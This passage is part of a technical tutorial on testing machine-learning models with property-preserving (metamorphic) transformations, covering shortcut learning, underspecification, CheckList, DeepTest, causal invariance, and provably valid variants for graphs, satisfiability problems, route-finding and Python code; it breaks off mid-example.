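# Testing generalisation with property-preserving transformations: how to build the variants, check them and read the results

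## What the method is and why a held-out test set is not enough

Testing with property-preserving transformations is a way to find out what a machine-learning model bases its answers on. A tester takes an input with a known right answer, changes it in a way that should not affect that answer, and checks whether the model still gives it. The method is most useful on models that already score well on ordinary tests, because a model can score well by relying on the wrong features of the input.

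Suppose a developer trains a classifier to identify photographs of cows. Almost every cow in the collection stands on grass, and the photographs without cows show no grass. The developer sets aside a random fifth of the collection before training, and the trained classifier gets 99% of those photographs right. It then misses a cow on a beach, because it had learned to detect grass. The held-out test could not reveal this, since nearly all the cows in it also stood on grass.

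The example of the cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, who ran pictures of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Newer models still have this weakness. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, sorted ordinary photographs by whether an object appears beside things that usually accompany it, and found that vision models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when the surrounding things were unusual. Some of those models date from before 2025, but DINOv3, released in 2025, still showed a gap of 8.6 points.

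In symbols, let x be an input and g(x) its right answer. The feature of the input that fixes this answer is the target property, here the presence of a cow. Whatever decides g(x) in practice (a proof, a program, a person or a panel) is the oracle. The model is a second function, f, which its developer hopes will agree with g. A transformation T turns x, the source item, into a variant T(x), and a source item together with all its variants makes up a family. T is a preserving transformation for x if

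g(T(x)) = g(x),

and the model passes on that variant if

f(T(x)) = g(x).

Let T replace the pasture behind the cow with a beach. The correct label is "cow" for both images, so the first equation holds. A model that detects only grass outputs "cow" for the original and "no cow" for the variant, so the second equation fails.

The first equation concerns only the input and the task, so a tester can check it before running any model. It can hold for one input and fail for another. For example, a mirror image of a cow still shows a cow, but a mirror image of the letter b shows a d. The second equation compares the model's answer with the right one. A tester who does not know g(x) can check only whether f(T(x)) = f(x), and a model that makes the same mistake on x and T(x) will pass that weaker test. Some transformations should change the right answer, in a direction that the tester can state beforehand.

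### Why a random split cannot tell two rules apart

Training examples come from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution. A held-out test uses examples that the developer set aside at random, so they also come from P. It works well for catching a model that has memorised its training examples and cannot handle new ones of the same kind. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as one in which cows stand on beaches.

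Some arithmetic shows how little the held-out test can do beyond its own job. Take 1,000 held-out photographs, 500 of them with cows, and let 10 of the cows stand somewhere other than grass. A rule that looks for grass gets 990 right. A rule that looks for the shape of a cow, but misses one cow in fifty because of blur, also gets 990 right. The scores are equal and the rules have almost nothing in common. More generally, for any two models f₁ and f₂,

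|accuracy of f₁ on P − accuracy of f₂ on P| ≤ probability under P that f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x).

If the two models seldom disagree on inputs from P, their scores on P must be close. A larger test set from P only makes the estimates of those scores more precise. To tell the models apart, a tester needs inputs on which they disagree, and a transformation can supply such inputs.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a simple experiment. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or going by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement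 but no better than guessing once position no longer matched the category, so it had been using position. The training pictures don't show that shape is the intended rule. The people who set the task have to specify that, so the method begins by stating the target property.

The term "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply to large language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train these models in several stages on different data and often disclose little about the first and largest stage. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining text but nothing in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. If the model failed on that request, it would be failing to follow instructions despite having the relevant knowledge. Testers can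 still use the method on such models because the two equations above require no knowledge of the training data. What a pass means does depend on that data, though, because a variant that looks novel to the tester may have been in the training set.

### Equal scores, different models

Training data that rewards grass detection explains only part of these failures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on the same data can fail differently. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the period, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies shared data and code and differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation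 of about 0.1 percentage points.

D'Amour and colleagues then ran all 50 copies on ImageNet-C, the same held-out photographs with artificial damage. On the most heavily pixelated version, the average score fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on the clean photographs. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a copy's score on the clean photographs and its score on the damaged ones. Pixelation that heavy may have made some pictures unreadable to anybody, which would explain part of the fall in the average but not the spread, because every copy was tested on the same pictures.

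They call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3. Both pairs fit the early data but forecast different epidemics; in one simulated comparison, the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

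D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in language. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to score how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, all the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90. They also measured how closely each version's association of professions with women or men followed American employment figures, and these correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

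These results all come from models from 2020 or earlier, and the problem may be smaller in the larger models built since. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. Larger models' predictions converged again late in training, while smaller models' never did, and convergence was faster and more reliable on frequent words than on rare ones. This does not show how similarly two such models would behave on deliberately altered inputs. Until there is evidence on that, a tester should apply a result only to the trained model that was tested, and should test any retrained copy separately.

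### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software engineers arrived at much the same technique while working on a different problem. Testing a program requires an oracle, a way to tell whether the program's output is correct, and often none is available. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. For example, people run large physical simulations because they do not know the result, so they have nothing to compare the output with.

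Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way round this in *Metamorphic Testing*. They made new tests from the ones a program had passed, which testers at the time mostly set aside. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. A tester can swap the end points and run the program again, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

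Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the sine function as the standard illustration. For every x,

sin(x) = sin(π − x).

Suppose a programmer computes the sine with the short formula P(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only near zero. A tester who has no table of sines runs it on x = 1 and gets 0.842, which looks reasonable. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x gives a second input, π − 1 ≈ 2.142, for which the program returns 0.880. The two outputs should be equal up to rounding, but they differ, so the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the sine of either number. The test does not reveal which output is wrong (the second is much further from the true value). It would also miss some faults, such as a program that returns 0 for every input, because that program satisfies the relation.

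A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) says that if a given relation holds between the inputs, then a given relation must hold between the outputs. The output relation need not be equality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should never report more results after the user adds a word to the query. They also note that earlier authors had checked numerical programs against mathematical identities, and they credit Chen with extending this to relations of any type.

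The method extends easily from programs to learned models. Cho and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 whether the second of two sentences followed from the first. The model answered that the matter was open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second sentence did follow. At least one of the answers had to be wrong, and seeing this required no label. Most machine-learning test sets do have labels, which give the tester more to work with than Chen had. If T preserves the target property, every variant has the same label as its source item, so one labelled photograph yields as many labelled tests as there are suitable transformations.

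### New data, training data and two ways to go wrong

A developer worried about beaches could also photograph cows on beaches. Beery and colleagues did something similar with automatic wildlife cameras. They trained a classifier on pictures from some camera sites, then tested it at those sites and at new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The use of real photographs is a major strength of the study. But a new site changes the background, the light, the mix of animals and sometimes the make of camera all at once, and the researchers had to check separately that the mix of animals did not explain the gap. A transformation can change the background of a photograph without changing the animal, so if the classifier gets the source item right and the variant wrong, there are far fewer possible causes. However, the altered picture may not look like anything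 a camera would produce.

Many developers also use these transformations in training. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes data augmentation as adding transformed copies of the training examples to the training set, with their labels unchanged. Augmentation changes the model, whereas a test only measures it. A developer who uses the same transformation for both will learn mainly whether the training worked.

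The method has two main risks, which bias the result in opposite directions. The first is that T does not preserve the target property, so the variant is invalid and the tester may mark a correct answer wrong. This happens easily with language, because a misspelling can produce a different word and a paraphrase can shift the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports on some 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4 and two other language models from before 2025. When the researchers read 937 of the apparent failures, they found that only about 62% were real. Invalid variants were one of several causes of the false failures. Another is that two acceptable answers can differ in wording.

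Gairola and colleagues took precautions against this in a set of computer-generated scenes that put objects alongside others they never appear with in a standard photograph collection. Human raters, asked to list what they saw, named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of those with unusual combinations, so it was still easy to see. The score of a fine-tuned DINOv3 model fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

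The other risk is that T preserves the property and leaves the shortcut in place as well. Let h(x) be the feature that the model really uses, so that f(x) = k(h(x)) for some function k. If h(T(x)) = h(x), then

f(T(x)) = k(h(T(x))) = k(h(x)) = f(x),

and the model passes every time, whatever h may be. Flip the pasture photograph from left to right and the grass is still there. A grass detector will pass a thousand such flips. Training offers a parallel. The classifier of Beery and colleagues had seen flipped, cropped and recoloured pictures throughout its training, and its error rate still doubled at the new sites. Gairola and colleagues compared several augmentations directly. With ordinary flips and crops, DINOv3 scored 22.2 points lower on the generated scenes with unusual company than on those with usual company. Random colour changes left that gap at 22.5. Pasting extra objects into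 the training pictures, which breaks up the usual company, removed it. On real photographs the contrast was much weaker: the gap of 5.5 points fell to 4.6 with colour changes and to 4.1 with pasting.

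## Stating the property and how the answer should respond

The condition g(T(x)) = g(x) means nothing until the tester defines g. For some tasks, it is wrong to require only that the variant mean the same as the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label.

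Testers easily confuse five things that a transformation might preserve: the meaning of the input, its correct answer, its difficulty, whether it has an answer, and whether a model ought to comply with it. An invariance test expects the model's answer to stay the same across a family, so the correct answer must stay the same too. The other four matter because people use them as stand-ins for the correct answer, or because a change in one of them can make the model fail for a separate reason.

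### Meaning, answer, difficulty, answerability and acceptability

An edit can also change the meaning of a text without changing the answer. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), changes what a restaurant review means but not how favourable it is. Cho and colleagues point out that "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer, whereas replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise its sentiment score. Both edits swap a word for a synonym, so we can call synonym substitution a preserving transformation only for a specified task.

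In mathematics, the usual trouble is that an edit can change a problem's difficulty. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit hard competition problems in two ways, and kept 279 pairs of edits. Both edits were small and changed the answer, but the original method still worked after one of them, while the other made a harder method necessary.

In one source item, the solver must find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices meet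 the condition and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the versions that kept the method and 78.5% of those that did not. Its score fell when a problem needed a new method, but not when it only needed a new answer. The problems that needed a new method were also harder, so the fall does not by itself show that o1-mini had memorised the old methods. To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's errors came from applying a remembered method where it no longer fitted. Twenty errors support only a rough estimate, but it suggests that ordinary difficulty explained more than half. New numbers can make a problem harder even when the method stays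 the same, so a tester who wants to attribute a drop in score to surface features has to keep difficulty fixed too.

A variant can also become unanswerable. One misspelling in Cho and colleagues' tests turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model that reasonably asks what the word means will be marked wrong if the expected answer is still "Santiago". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, treat answerability as a separate property. Their questions include ones with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. They found that extra training to improve reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining such questions. A tester therefore can't rely on the model to point out that a variant has become unanswerable.

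Whether a model should comply is a separate question. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). It also has 200 contrasting requests that a model should refuse, such as how to "kill a person". Changing those few words reverses the right response. Without the unsafe requests, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. By contrast, disguising the wording of a harmful request doesn't change the right response. The model should still refuse, even if the new wording gets it to comply.

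### Four ways for the right answer to respond

Once the tester has settled on the property, the next decision is how the right answer should respond to the change. The simplest relation is that it stays the same. More generally it may change by a known rule. *DeepRoad* (2018), a study of self-driving software, gives the general form. If S is the rule that turns the old answer into the new one, then

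g(T(x)) = S(g(x)).

For the sine function, T can reverse the sign of the input and S the sign of the output, since sin(−x) = −sin(x). In an invariance test, S leaves the output unchanged. Language tasks have such rules too. If a tester joins two sentences, a program that picks out names should return all the names it found in either sentence. If a program reports that Anna is Ben's parent, it should report that Ben is Anna's child when the tester reverses the pair.

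Often the tester knows the direction of the change but not its size. Adding an insult to a complaint should not make the complaint more favourable, so if g is a sentiment score,

g(T(x)) ≤ g(x).

A directional test checks for a change that the tester has stated beforehand, either as a rule or as a direction. A stated direction has to allow for an unchanged score, because a complaint already at the bottom of the scale cannot go any lower.

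The fourth possibility is that the answer stays within a tolerance:

d(g(T(x)), g(x)) ≤ ε,

where d measures how far apart two answers are and ε is the largest gap that the tester will accept. Segura, Durán and colleagues, in *A Template–Based Approach to Describing Metamorphic Relations*, give an example from web search. Reversing the order of the search terms should produce similar results, and they measure similarity as the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either.

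Cho and colleagues searched the literature on language tasks and collected 191 relations from 44 papers. The most common expectation is that the answer stays the same, and the second most common is that it changes. Requiring a change determines the new answer if there are only two labels, but it is a weak test with three or more, because a model can answer the original correctly, get the variant wrong and still pass.

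Two sentiment relations in the collection also conflict, which shows why the tester has to state the property first. Under one, the sentiment should stay the same when the tester reverses the case of every letter. Under the other, it should get stronger when the tester puts nouns and adjectives in capitals. Reversing the case of a lower-case review also puts its nouns and adjectives in capitals, so the two relations predict different results for much the same edit. Either can be right, depending on whether the tester counts the emphasis that capitals add as part of sentiment.

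Even "the same answer" needs a definition when the model writes free text. Cho and colleagues compared such answers with a program that scores how similar two texts are. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent reply in different words. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a testing tool that applies 36 of the collected relations to unlabelled inputs. Without labels, the relation is the test's only definition of correct behaviour, so nothing else can reveal a mistake caused by loose wording.

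### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a procedure for testing language models. The tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and the columns are three types of test: minimum functionality, invariance and directional. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple new examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model should not rate as negative. This type of test involves no transformation.

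The same kind of edit can require a different answer in one task but not in another. In a sentiment task, changing a place name should not affect the answer. In a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them should make the answer "no", while changing a person's name in both should not affect the answer.

In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on commercial sentiment services. The invariance tests switched locations, and a changed label counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 20.8% of these. The directional tests added a negative phrase such as "You are lame", and the service failed if its score became more favourable by more than 0.1. Google's failed 34.6% of these. The failure rates are out of date, but the procedure is still useful.

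Two user studies examined whether the procedure helps people find faults. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a sentiment service that the company had already tested extensively. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, so the team may have found some of these faults simply because it spent five hours concentrating on the task.

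In the other study, eighteen people with experience of language models each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detected duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six got a list of capabilities to consider, and six got the list and a tool for generating examples from templates.

| Help given | Tests written, average | Faults worth fixing, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
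| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain in faults found came from giving people a list of what to think about before they wrote any tests. The participants rated the severity of the faults themselves, though a new user who re-rated them reached nearly the same totals. A more serious limitation is that the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. The study supports deciding on capabilities first, but it provides no direct evidence on how well people write invariance or directional tests.

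### Steering in the rain

A car can follow the same road safely at slightly different steering angles, so a test can't just check whether the angle changed, as it could with a label such as "positive". Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *DeepTest* when they tested three neural networks from a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. They changed the brightness of camera images, blurred or rotated them, or added fog or rain, and compared the networks' steering angles.

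Demanding identical angles would have produced many false alarms, so they set a tolerance. Let a be the angle that a person assigned to the source image, f(T(x)) the network's angle for the variant, and E the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The network passes if

(a − f(T(x)))² ≤ λE,

where the tester chooses λ. The number of reported faults depends heavily on that choice. For added rain, the three networks together had 6,133 faults at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. A tester who picks λ after seeing these counts is in effect picking the result.

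The formula also has the awkward effect of giving a less accurate network a wider tolerance, because E is the network's own error. The networks express angles in units of 25 degrees. At λ = 5, the Rambo network, with an error of 0.05, may be off by √0.25 = 0.5 units, or 12.5 degrees. The Epoch network, with an error of 0.10, may be off by √0.5 ≈ 0.71 units, or nearly 18 degrees, although a limit based on what is safe on the road would be the same for both.

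Tian and colleagues also had to exclude transformations that changed the correct angle itself, such as a rotation of 30 degrees. They kept only those simple transformations on which a network's average error stayed close to its error on the unaltered images. This removes invalid variants, but it also removes any valid transformation that the network consistently handles badly, which a tester would want to know about. Whether a transformation counts as preserving should not depend on the model's performance.

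They did not filter the images with rain and fog, because they assumed that neither changes the correct steering angle. That assumption is reasonable for a light drizzle on a straight road, but on a sharp bend a careful driver may take a different line in the wet, so the safe angle may differ from the one in sunshine. The researchers checked the faults reported at λ = 5 by hand and judged 130 of about 6,300 to be false alarms. The low figure suggests that obvious false alarms were rare, although they describe their inspection as subjective and approximate.

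### What causes what

All these relations compare a source item with a variant. Sometimes a tester has no variants, only ordinary data in which each input appears once. Veitch and colleagues used the theory of cause and effect to work out what such data can reveal. Let Z be a feature that should not influence the answer, and let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

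f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases of probability zero. A source item and its variant are an attempt to produce such a pair. Ordinary data never contain both members, but an invariant model leaves a statistical trace in them: its predictions are independent of Z in one of two senses. Which sense applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

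Suppose a model predicts the star rating Y of a film review from its text X, and the genre Z should not matter. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. Of 100 comedies, 80 have good ratings, compared with 40 of 100 horror films. The model uses only wording that genre does not affect, and it labels 90% of the good ratings and 10% of the bad ones as good. It therefore predicts "good" for 72 + 2 = 74 comedies and 36 + 6 = 42 horror films. These totals differ by genre even though changing the genre would not change any prediction. Among films with the same rating, the model predicts "good" at the same rate in both genres. The test should therefore check that the prediction f(X) is independent of Z *given Y*.

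Another task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful. They vote after reading the review, so the input causes the label Y. Let Z be whether the review is favourable. Suppose books attract more favourable reviews, and people who buy books are more likely to vote "helpful". Favourable reviews will then collect more votes without being any more useful. This is confounding, because a third factor, the type of product, influences both Z and Y. Under confounding, the right check is that f(X) is independent of Z *overall*.

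Consider a model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review, and let half the reviews of each kind be detailed. It predicts "helpful" for 50% of the favourable reviews and 50% of the unfavourable ones, so it passes. Checking only the reviews that readers did find helpful would give a misleading result, as these invented figures show:

| | Detailed, voted helpful | Short, voted helpful | Share the model calls helpful |
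|---|---|---|---|
| 100 favourable reviews | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45/70 = 64% |
| 100 unfavourable reviews | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30/40 = 75% |

The gap between 64% and 75% would make the model look biased by sentiment, even though it ignores sentiment completely. If the link between Z and Y came from how somebody selected the data rather than from a third factor, the check given Y would be the right one here too, under some further assumptions.

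Veitch and colleagues tested this by training versions of BERT with a penalty for violating one of the two kinds of independence. The matching penalty made the models less sensitive to swapped adjectives in product reviews. On data where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made them more sensitive.

Passing the right check is still weak evidence. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independences limits how often a model's answer would change if Z changed. In one of their constructions, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U is the result of a fair coin toss, and the output is 1 exactly when Z and U differ. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z. Changing Z still reverses the output every time, but half the cases flip from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, so the overall proportions stay the same. A tester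 who can make variants should therefore run them, even if the model has passed a check on ordinary data.

The causal account also shows that changing one attribute of a text can alter the correct label through another. Veitch and colleagues note that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A transformation that makes a review both more enthusiastic and longer may therefore change its correct helpfulness label. The tester has to decide whether length should change with sentiment or stay fixed.

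### A written specification

Segura and colleagues found that published descriptions of metamorphic relations often left out information that readers needed, and proposed a standard template. The writer names the domain, defines the terms, lists any conditions under which the relation applies, and states the relation as "if … then …". For example, they confined their search-engine relation to queries that return between 1 and 20 results. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of relations written by ChatGPT, adds two rules for wording. The description must specify exactly how to derive the new input from the old one, and the statement of the expected output must not contain words such as "may" or "could".

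For a learned model, the statement must also specify the target property, the features meant to vary and the precise scope. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) express scope as a starting distribution D and a set of transformations that leave labels unchanged. Each transformation T in the set produces a new distribution, T(D), and the aim is low error on all of them. A result for rotations of up to 5 degrees therefore does not guarantee low error at 30 degrees.

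Here are two specifications in this form. The limits in them are illustrative, and a tester should fix such numbers before running the model.

| Entry | Sentiment of messages to an airline | Steering in light rain |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | The writer's opinion of the airline: positive, neutral or negative | The range of steering angles that is safe for this road at this speed |
| Scope | English messages that name exactly one city; replace it with a city drawn at random from a fixed list of 200 | Daylight images from one front camera at under 50 km/h; add rain with a named filter at a fixed strength |
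| Relation | The label stays the same | The angle stays within 2 degrees of the one a person assigned to the source image |
| Excluded cases | The city's name is part of another name, or the choice of city itself expresses an opinion | The rain hides the lane markings, or a careful driver would take a different line in the wet |
| Features meant to vary | The city's name, and with it the country, the length of the word and how common it is | Streaks, contrast and small details; the position of the camera and the shape of the road stay fixed |

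## Generating variants whose preservation can be proved

Once a tester has specified which changes should preserve the right answer, a mathematical rule can prove that they do for graphs, logical formulas and programs. If the rule's conditions hold, the variant's answer follows from the source item's answer, so nobody has to read the variant or solve the problem again. Reversible text encodings and arithmetic problems with replaceable numbers offer similar guarantees. The proof covers only the step from source item to variant, so if the source item has a wrong label, every variant made from it inherits the error.

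### Names that carry no information

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. To describe a graph to a language model, a tester has to number the vertices, and the numbering is arbitrary. For example, if three vertices have the edges 1–2 and 2–3, and 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 2, the edges become 3–1 and 1–2, and the graph is still a chain of three. The tester must give each vertex a different new number and use the new numbers in the question too. The number of edges then stays the same. If the question is which vertex has the most edges, the answer changes from 2 to 1, so the tester has to renumber the expected answer as well.

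In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) renumbered the vertices of each graph in a large test collection in ten random ways. They then sorted the list of edges, so that a shuffled list could not explain any difference in the results. In one task, the vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, and the model must find the largest set of edges that share no vertex. In the original collection, one group always had the lowest numbers. G1, a model with extra training on graph problems of this kind, was less accurate once the renumbering had mixed the two groups' numbers, which suggests that it had been relying on the pattern.

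Describing a graph in a different format also preserves it, but may change how much work the task takes. Edges are easy to count from a list of edges, but a table with an entry for every pair of vertices has 10,000 entries for a graph of 100 vertices, however few edges there are. Renumbering leaves the amount of work the same, so it is better for a tester who wants to keep difficulty fixed.

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) tests directly whether language models can recognise a renumbered graph, by asking them whether two descriptions are of the same graph. When shown a graph and a renumbered copy of it, the models tended to answer that the graphs were different, and explaining that the numbering was irrelevant helped only a little. A model that tends to answer "different" will still score well on pairs of graphs that really are different.

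*LGMT* (2026) applies renaming to logic problems, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The tester may rename an object or a relation, but must replace the name everywhere and use one that is not already in the problem. Reusing a name can change the answer. For example, "Anna is a cat" does not follow from the premises "Tom is a cat" and "Anna is a dog", but it does if the tester renames Tom to Anna, because the first premise becomes "Anna is a cat".

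### Formulas, and rules that work for only one answer

The input to a satisfiability problem is a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. For example, (x or y) and (not x) is satisfiable because both clauses are true when x is false and y is true.

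Reordering a formula's clauses or exchanging its variables' names does not affect satisfiability, as *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) points out. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes doubling a formula by adding a copy in which every variable has a new name. The two halves share no variables, and a solution to one gives a solution to the other, so the doubled formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

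A tester can also add a clause that the existing ones imply. For example, (x or y) and (not x or y) together imply y, because the second clause requires y when x is true and the first requires it when x is false. More generally, (x or A) and (not x or B), where A and B stand for any further literals, together imply (A or B), which is called their resolvent. Every solution of a formula containing both clauses already satisfies the resolvent, so adding it removes no solutions, and adding a clause never creates any. The variant therefore has exactly the same solutions, but it may be easier to solve. In the example, the new clause directly states that y is true.

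Other changes give one-sided preservation, meaning that they preserve one answer but not the other. Adding a literal to a clause gives the clause another way to be true, so a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable, but an unsatisfiable one may become satisfiable. For example, adding y to the first clause of the unsatisfiable formula x and (not x) produces (x or y) and (not x), which is satisfiable.

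| Change | Satisfiable formula | Unsatisfiable formula |
|---|---|---|
| Add a literal to a clause | Stays satisfiable | May become satisfiable |
| Remove a literal, leaving at least one in the clause | May become unsatisfiable | Stays unsatisfiable |
| Add a clause | May become unsatisfiable | Stays unsatisfiable |
| Remove a clause | Stays satisfiable | May become satisfiable |

The tester therefore needs to know the source item's answer before choosing a rule. Knowing a solution allows many more changes. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tester may then add and remove literals freely, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. For example, (x or not y or z) and (not x or y) is solved by setting x and y to true. The tester can change it to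 (x or not z) and (y or z), and the same solution still works. If the tester knows a group of clauses in an unsatisfiable formula that cannot all be true together, they can keep that group and change everything else.

Scores from one-sided rules can mislead, because every variant of a satisfiable formula is satisfiable, and a model that always answers "satisfiable" passes them all. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses matched pairs of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, so that always answering "satisfiable" gives no advantage. It also translates formulas into other problems, such as choosing a limited number of vertices in a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. A correct translation preserves the yes-or-no answer even though the two problems look very different.

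Geisler and colleagues also found a rule for the travelling salesman problem, in which the solver looks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Suppose the tester knows the shortest trip, and P and Q are neighbours on it. Visiting a new point Z between them adds a detour of

w(P, Z) + w(Z, Q) − w(P, Q),

where w is the distance between two points. If the detour would be longer between any other pair of points, the new shortest trip is the old one with Z between P and Q.

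To see why, suppose that the new shortest trip visited Z between some other points R and S. Removing Z would leave a trip through the old points, which must be at least as long as the old shortest trip. So the new trip would be at least as long as the old shortest trip plus the detour between R and S. Putting Z between P and Q gives a shorter trip, a contradiction. For example, the shortest trip around the corners of a square with sides of 10 has length 40. A new point just outside the middle of one side, at a distance of 1, adds a detour of about 0.2 if visited between the ends of that side and at least 3.0 anywhere else, so the new shortest trip has length of about 40.2. The right answer changes, but the tester knows the new one without running a solver.

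### Programs

For programs, the target property is usually behaviour. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of a code base as equivalent if, on every input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same external effects, and either both stop or both run for ever. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but a tester can avoid the problem by making variants only with rules that guarantee it.

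This Python function adds up the prices above a limit and takes off 1 for each of them:

```python
def discounted(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit:
            total = total + p
            count = count + 1
    return total - count
```

With prices of 5, 12 and 20 and a limit of 10, it returns 32 − 2 = 30.

The first change is to rename `total` to `t`. The new name must not already mean something else in that part of the program. Such a clash is known as name capture. If the tester chose `p`, the loop would keep overwriting the running total, and the function would return 38.

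The next step swaps the two lines inside the `if`. This is safe because neither line sets a variable that the other uses, so they have no data dependence. If both lines printed something, swapping them would change the order of the output, so a tester has to check for side effects too.

Finally, replace the `for` loop with a `while` loop that counts through the positions in the list:

```python
def discounted(prices, limit):
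    t = 0
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        p = prices[i]
        if p > limit:
            count = count + 1
            t = t + p
        i = i + 1
    return t - count
```

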